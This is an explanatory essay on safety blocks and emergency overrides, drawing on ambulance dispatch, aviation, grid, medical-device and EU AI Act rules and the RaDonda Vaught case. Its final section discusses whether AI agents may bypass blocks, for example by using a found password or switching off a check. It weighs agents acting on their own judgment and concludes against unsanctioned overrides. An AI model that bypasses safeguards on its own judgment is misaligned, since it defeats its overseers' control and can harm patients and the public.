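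An agent that dispatches ambulances should send a crew as soon as the chance of a cardiac arrest passes the threshold, then keep asking questions and recall the crew if the answers rule out an emergency. If a safeguard blocks the agent, a human call-taker should take over and immediately receive the address and everything the caller has said. If no call-taker is available within ten seconds, the system should send the nearest free ambulance anyway.

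When only one ambulance is free, a supervisor might get 30 seconds to decide before the system follows the service's written rule for its last ambulance. The log should link each call to the ambulance's arrival time and the hospital's diagnosis. The service could then count the emergencies the agent underrated and the crews it sent needlessly.

### Testing a block before deployment

Tests on everyday work will miss many of these problems because urgent cases are rare. If a block makes no false stops in 300 urgent cases, testers can be fairly confident that its false-stop rate for urgent cases is below about 1%. But if only one action in 1,000 is urgent, they will have to check about 300,000 actions to find that many. They can find urgent cases faster by collecting them from old records and from staff who remember them. The collection should also include wrong actions that look urgent, because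 otherwise a block that allowed everything would pass.

Drills test the staff and the fallback as well as the software. A hospital could have an agent refuse a needed dose for a training mannequin at three in the morning, and time how long the staff take to start the drug. If a patient would need the drug within two minutes and the staff take six to find the override, the fallback is too slow. Some of the staff should be new to the ward, and the hospital should repeat the drill with the network down and with the person who normally grants overrides away.

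Testers should give thousands of simulated copies of a system the same fault at once. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked well enough in small power cuts, so a test with one car at one dark junction would probably have found nothing wrong. Testers should measure how many copies stop, how long people take to answer them, and whether the copies restart safely. They should also try two failures together, such as a power cut and an overloaded phone network, because a storm or an earthquake can easily cause both.

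Before turning on a block, its operator can also test it on real work by recording which actions it would have stopped, without stopping any. Suppose it would have blocked 1,000 actions and allowed 99,000. Experts review a random 200 from each group and find that 40 of the actions it would have blocked were right and one of those it would have allowed was wrong. This suggests that the block would have wrongly stopped about 200 actions and missed about 500 that it should have stopped.

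The estimate of false stops is fairly good, but the estimate of missed stops is based on a single case. The true number of missed stops could plausibly be anywhere from about a dozen to 2,700, so the experts should review many more of the allowed actions before anyone relies on the estimate. If the operator counted every blocked action as a caught error, as happens with some infusion pump logs, it would record 1,000 successes and no false or missed stops.

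## Who sets the default, and who may override it?

Several parties usually share control over a block. For a hospital infusion pump, a regulator reviews the design, the manufacturer decides what kinds of limit the pump can enforce, a hospital team chooses the limits, and the nurse can override a soft limit, but the patient has no say. If an AI agent sets the dose, it too might get past a limit.

People who write a rule in advance have time to study many cases, but they can't see the patient or aircraft that the rule will affect. The person on the spot can, but may have only seconds to decide. American rules for aviation, health care and the power grid deal with this by allowing exceptions in an emergency and providing for a review afterwards of how people used them.

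### Permission to break a rule

Pilots have the widest permission. The federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) makes the pilot the "final authority" on operating the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any of the general flying rules in the same part of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report if it asks for one, according to Angle of Attack's *Responsibility and Authority of the Pilot in Command*. A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible, under FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

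This permission lifts legal prohibitions but doesn't override machinery. An American pilot who lands an A320 as the Lufthansa crew did at Warsaw may break almost any flight rule to stop the aircraft, but still can't deploy the spoilers until the sensors detect a landing. An engineer who builds in a hard limit can therefore take away a power that the law gives.

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital must restrict electronic health records to people and programs with access rights (eCFR, *Technical safeguards*). It must also have a procedure for getting necessary records in an emergency, and it must record and examine activity in its systems. The emergency procedure is "required", while automatic logoff and encryption are "addressable", which means a hospital can use an alternative if it documents why the usual measure would be unreasonable.

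The regulation doesn't define an emergency or specify who may use the procedure or how quickly it must work. A hospital could probably comply with a procedure that takes 20 minutes, even though that would be too slow to help an unconscious patient with a drug allergy. The law on sharing records is less of an obstacle. Doctors may share a patient's information for treatment without the patient's authorisation, as the US health department explained in a notice for Texas (HHS, 2025).

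The cybersecurity standards for the North American grid define an emergency more closely. Lew Folkerth, a consultant at one of the regional bodies that oversee the standards, explains the definition in ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Exceptional Circumstances* (2023), a column he wrote in 2018. ("CIP" stands for critical infrastructure protection.) An exceptional circumstance has to affect safety or the reliability of the grid, and has to involve or threaten at least one of eight conditions, or something similar:

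- danger to someone's life or health
- a natural disaster
- civil unrest
- equipment or software that has failed or is about to fail
- a cyberattack that calls for emergency help
- a response by the emergency services
- an agreement under which utilities send each other help
- a large-scale shortage of staff

In exceptional circumstances, utilities could set aside certain requirements in six areas: security training, authorising access, handling visitors, keeping security logs, testing new equipment for vulnerabilities, and controlling temporarily connected devices such as laptops. Poor planning and a lack of resources don't count as exceptional circumstances, so a utility that bought too little disk space for its logs can't claim the exception.

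Even this careful list has a gap. Suppose a storm damages a substation and another utility sends a repair crew. Under the standards, the crew can enter without the usual security training but not without a background check, which the utility has no time to do. Folkerth advises utilities to plan to let the crew in anyway, knowing this violates the standard, and afterwards to report the violation and reset any passwords the crew received. His advice isn't binding, but it is sensible, and it shows that even with written exceptions, someone may still have to break a rule and answer for it.

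FERC (2026) ruled in March on a different exception, which excuses a utility from some security requirements if its equipment can't meet them. Utilities previously had to apply for approval, but under the new standards they can decide for themselves whether they qualify. FERC accepted this but ordered NERC to set clear criteria, make utilities report when they use the exception, and send FERC an annual summary. Although this exception is for equipment limitations, the same arrangement would suit an emergency override. People could act immediately, and the regulator could still find out if overrides had become routine, as they did in Norwegian hospitals.

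### What regulators require of devices and AI

In 2014 the FDA advised manufacturers that security controls should not "unreasonably hinder access" to a medical device intended for emergency use, as Health Data Management's *FDA Guidance Targets Medical Device Security* reported. The current guidance, FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), replaces the 2014 guidance and has no equivalent sentence. It recommends that devices "deny by default", meaning they refuse anything they don't expressly permit, such as a connection from an unknown computer.

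Under the FDA's current guidance, manufacturers should weigh benefits and risks before they let a security event affect a device's normal function. They should also treat delayed care as a safety risk and make sure that security controls don't create new dangers for patients. A careful manufacturer could infer from this that an unfamiliar doctor may need urgent access to a heart implant. But the sentence in the earlier version made the point directly, and the FDA could restore it without weakening the rest. Neither version is legally binding.

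Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output. These overseers must also be able to stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a "halt in a safe state". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

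These articles don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include critical infrastructure and the dispatch of emergency services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by EU safety laws, according to *AI Act*, a PubAffairs Bruxelles report on the political deal behind the amendment.

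The EU rules deal better with an AI system that acts wrongly than with one that wrongly refuses to act. If a system wrongly stops a patient's drip, a stop button is of little help to the nurse. The power to override an output may cover a refusal, but the nurse also needs a way to restart the drug, and Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't expressly require one. The article is also based on the assumption that there is a safe state to halt in.

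Government advice on AI agents is voluntary so far. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several other agencies published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. They advised against letting large language models make safety decisions in these systems, and asked operators to keep people responsible and have a way to run the equipment if the AI fails. Singapore's framework for AI agents, from January 2026, recommends limiting in advance what an agent can access and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

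Regulators can see incidents across a whole industry and make every company fix the same fault. But they are slow, and their mistakes spread widely, as with Germany's disconnection rule for solar panels. They therefore seem better placed to require an emergency procedure, a time limit and a report than to choose a dose or a voltage for every case.

### Manufacturers

A manufacturer decides whether an override exists, as Siemens did when it took the reset away from train drivers. It also knows the inside of the machine best. A driver can't tell whether restoring power will start a fire in a damaged component, and a radiotherapy operator can't see whether the filter is in front of the beam. The manufacturer should set the limits that guard against dangers users can't detect, and there is rarely a good reason to let a user override them.

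The manufacturer knows much less about the patients. It also hears more about overdoses than about wrongful blocks, so if it responds conscientiously to complaints, it will tend to make its products too strict. AI developers have the same problem. A hospital that builds an agent on a developer's model inherits the developer's blocks, and may discover them only when the agent stops.

### Hospitals that write their own limits

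Dose limits depend on the patients, so hospitals set them. In England, the hospital trust is responsible for the drug library, not the pump's manufacturer.

*Procurement, usability and adoption of 'smart' infusion pumps*, a report by England's health safety investigators (HSSIB), examines a case in which three patients at one trust received overdoses of the painkiller fentanyl in November 2018. The trust's pharmacist had chosen a single concentration of fentanyl for all three critical care units. During testing, two senior nurses pointed out that one unit used a different concentration, and the trust dropped the single concentration. Staff then had to enter the concentration each time they set up a pump.

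In all three cases, someone had entered the wrong drug concentration. One patient received about 600 micrograms instead of 25. The dose limits couldn't prevent this, because the pump calculates the dose from the concentration entered. If a syringe contains 50 micrograms per millilitre but the pump is set to 2, the pump will deliver 12.5 millilitres and record a dose of 25 micrograms, while the patient gets 625. Staff noticed the overdoses quickly, and none of the patients suffered serious harm.

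The best argument for local control is that the nurses were right about their unit. A limit or concentration chosen in London may not fit how a particular ward treats its patients. But the trust let each unit keep its own practice without dealing with the danger this created.

HSSIB found that trusts usually built their drug libraries to match local policies, which were often outdated or left out differences between wards. A pump can therefore block a dose for conflicting with a policy that doctors no longer follow. Some manufacturers passed old libraries from one trust to another to speed up the work, and nobody validated them nationally. Staff at the trusts understood from manufacturers that a library would take six to eight weeks to build, but two trusts needed more than a year.

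Changing a limit doesn't guarantee that every pump will use the new one. At one trust, more than 100 pumps missed an update, and staff took several days to find them and fix the problem. When another trust tried to correct a significant fault in its library, some pumps went back to an older version. The investigators also found that trusts often didn't look at the pumps' logs unless a patient had come to harm, so those trusts had little chance of noticing limits that blocked needed doses.

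The investigators recommended national drug libraries, which England did not have when they reported in 2020. A national library would save hospitals from repeating the same work, but an error in it would affect every hospital. The library would probably be safest as a starting point, with each hospital free to change a limit if it records the reason, names someone responsible and sets a date for review.

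### RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get Versed, a sedative the doctor had ordered for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into an electronic drug cabinet, but the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override, which gave her access to more drugs, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Vaught injected it, and Murphey died the next day.

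Vaught admitted the mistake immediately. Vanderbilt fired her, and the state nursing board revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge later sentenced her to three years' probation.

The prosecution's case rested on more than the override. The vial's cap had a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent, and vecuronium is a powder that the nurse has to mix with liquid, while midazolam comes as a liquid. Vaught missed these signs and didn't stay to monitor the patient.

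Vaught told the nursing board that nurses at the hospital used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluid, because a new records system had caused problems with the cabinets. A hospital official testified at the trial that those problems had ended weeks before Murphey died. If overrides were as common as Vaught said, needing one gave her no particular reason to be suspicious, just as the Therac-25's frequent faults no longer alarmed its operators.

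The hospital could have made this override safer without removing it by keeping paralysing drugs in a sealed emergency kit, where nobody would pick one up while looking for a sedative. Locking them away completely would be dangerous, because doctors sometimes need one within minutes to put in a breathing tube. The state prosecuted only the nurse, although the hospital had chosen which drugs the override would release.

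The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict could discourage nurses from reporting mistakes. It could also discourage them from using an override when they should. With the harms from the earlier hospital example, a nurse should give a drug if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If fear of prosecution makes a wrong drug seem three times as harmful, she will wait until she is 90% sure. Between 75% and 90%, she will wait even though the patient would be better off if she acted. Nobody seems to have measured whether the verdict has had this effect.

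A person who may override a block therefore needs some protection when an honest decision turns out badly. The fairest test is what the person knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. Vaught was still careless by that test, because she could have read the vial. A nurse who checks the drug and the dose, then overrides a limit to treat a poisoned patient, would not be careless even if the patient died. The hospital should also have to explain why an override became routine.

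### People who bear the harm

The people harmed by a wrongful block usually have the least power over it. A patient can't see the limits set in a pump, and someone waiting for an ambulance can't move a driverless car that is in the ambulance's way.

Even a city may have little power over the cars on its streets. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Austin officials had little authority over Waymo's cars when the company skipped a city council meeting about the blocked ambulance, and that the state's new registration requirement was not due to start until the end of May. Waymo had briefed officials privately, and one of its managers said a public forum was probably not the best place to discuss details. Private briefings don't let residents judge whether the company has fixed the problem, though the manager may be right about the engineering details.

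Residents and patients can't vote on each decision during an emergency, but they can help choose the default beforehand, as the patients with heart implants did when they explained which security devices they would refuse to wear. Their interests may conflict. A power line that shuts off at small faults protects a family living among dry trees but endangers a neighbour who depends on a ventilator. Residents and patients also have good reason to insist on counting the times a system wrongly blocks an action, which manufacturers and hospitals often leave out of their statistics.

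### Whether an AI agent may act past a block

An AI agent bypasses a block if a check stops an action and the agent gets the same result another way, for example by using a password it found or switching off the check. Asking again with better evidence and calling a person for help don't count as bypassing, and an agent in an emergency should normally do both.

One position is that an agent should never override a block. People can't yet reliably tell an agent that has found a real emergency from one that has misread a sensor or believed a lie. If an agent can override a block whenever it is convinced there is an emergency, the block offers no protection when the agent is wrong.

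In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it would much rather an agent facing an obstacle, such as a refused permission, report that it can't do the task than get round a safeguard. But it also writes that in most cases "failing to be helpful is costly", and asks agents to look for ways to keep working while they wait for a person. Anthropic accepts that an AI which never defies human oversight will sometimes fail to do so when it would have been right, and writes, "We hope these costs are small, but they might not be."

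A second position is to give the agent specific emergency powers in advance, such as permission to make one small increase in the dose of a blood pressure drug. The hospital has then decided when the block should lift, so the agent isn't defying it by acting. OpenAI's Model Spec, its guide to how its models should behave, fits this approach. It requires agents to act within an agreed scope of autonomy, which includes a time or condition at which they must stop unless someone renews the approval.

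Powers granted in advance don't help in an emergency that nobody foresaw. The repair crew without background checks had the same problem, but a manager could let the crew in and take responsibility for breaking the rule. An AI agent can't lose its licence or go to court, so a person has to take that responsibility.

The third position would let an agent use its own judgment, as a pilot may. An agent can read a whole medical record in seconds and may be the only one watching overnight. If it is right and no one else is available, someone could die because a strict rule stopped it from acting. But a pilot has passed years of tests, shares the danger with the passengers and commands only one aircraft. Thousands of copies of an agent may make the same mistake, and the language models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were often badly wrong about their own accuracy.

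An agent's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to whether it should override a check. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are right. A check wrongly blocks 18 (2%) of the right ones and correctly blocks 80 of the 100 wrong ones. The agent is right 90% of the time overall, but in only 18 of the 98 blocked cases, or about 18%. Given the harms in the hospital example, it should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, so overriding the block would usually do more harm than good.

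The answer changes if refusing is much more dangerous. If a wrong action still does 30 units of harm but wrongly refusing a right one does more than about 133, acting past the block does less expected harm, even though the agent is usually wrong when the check disagrees. This could happen with a bleeding patient, which is a good reason for people to change the block for bleeding patients beforehand. It is a much weaker reason to let the agent decide which patients are in that much danger, because the result depends on the agent getting that judgment right.

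For now, the best choice for urgent work seems to be to grant the agent powers in advance and forbid it to override any other block. The agent should always be free to raise the alarm. Anthropic, for example, says Claude should refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and businesses using its models can't remove this default.

People can also expand an agent's powers without first letting it break a rule. Each time a check blocks the agent, it can record what it would have done and why, and doctors or engineers can later judge whether that action would have been right. If they find that one kind of block was usually wrong in emergencies, they can loosen it for every copy of the agent.
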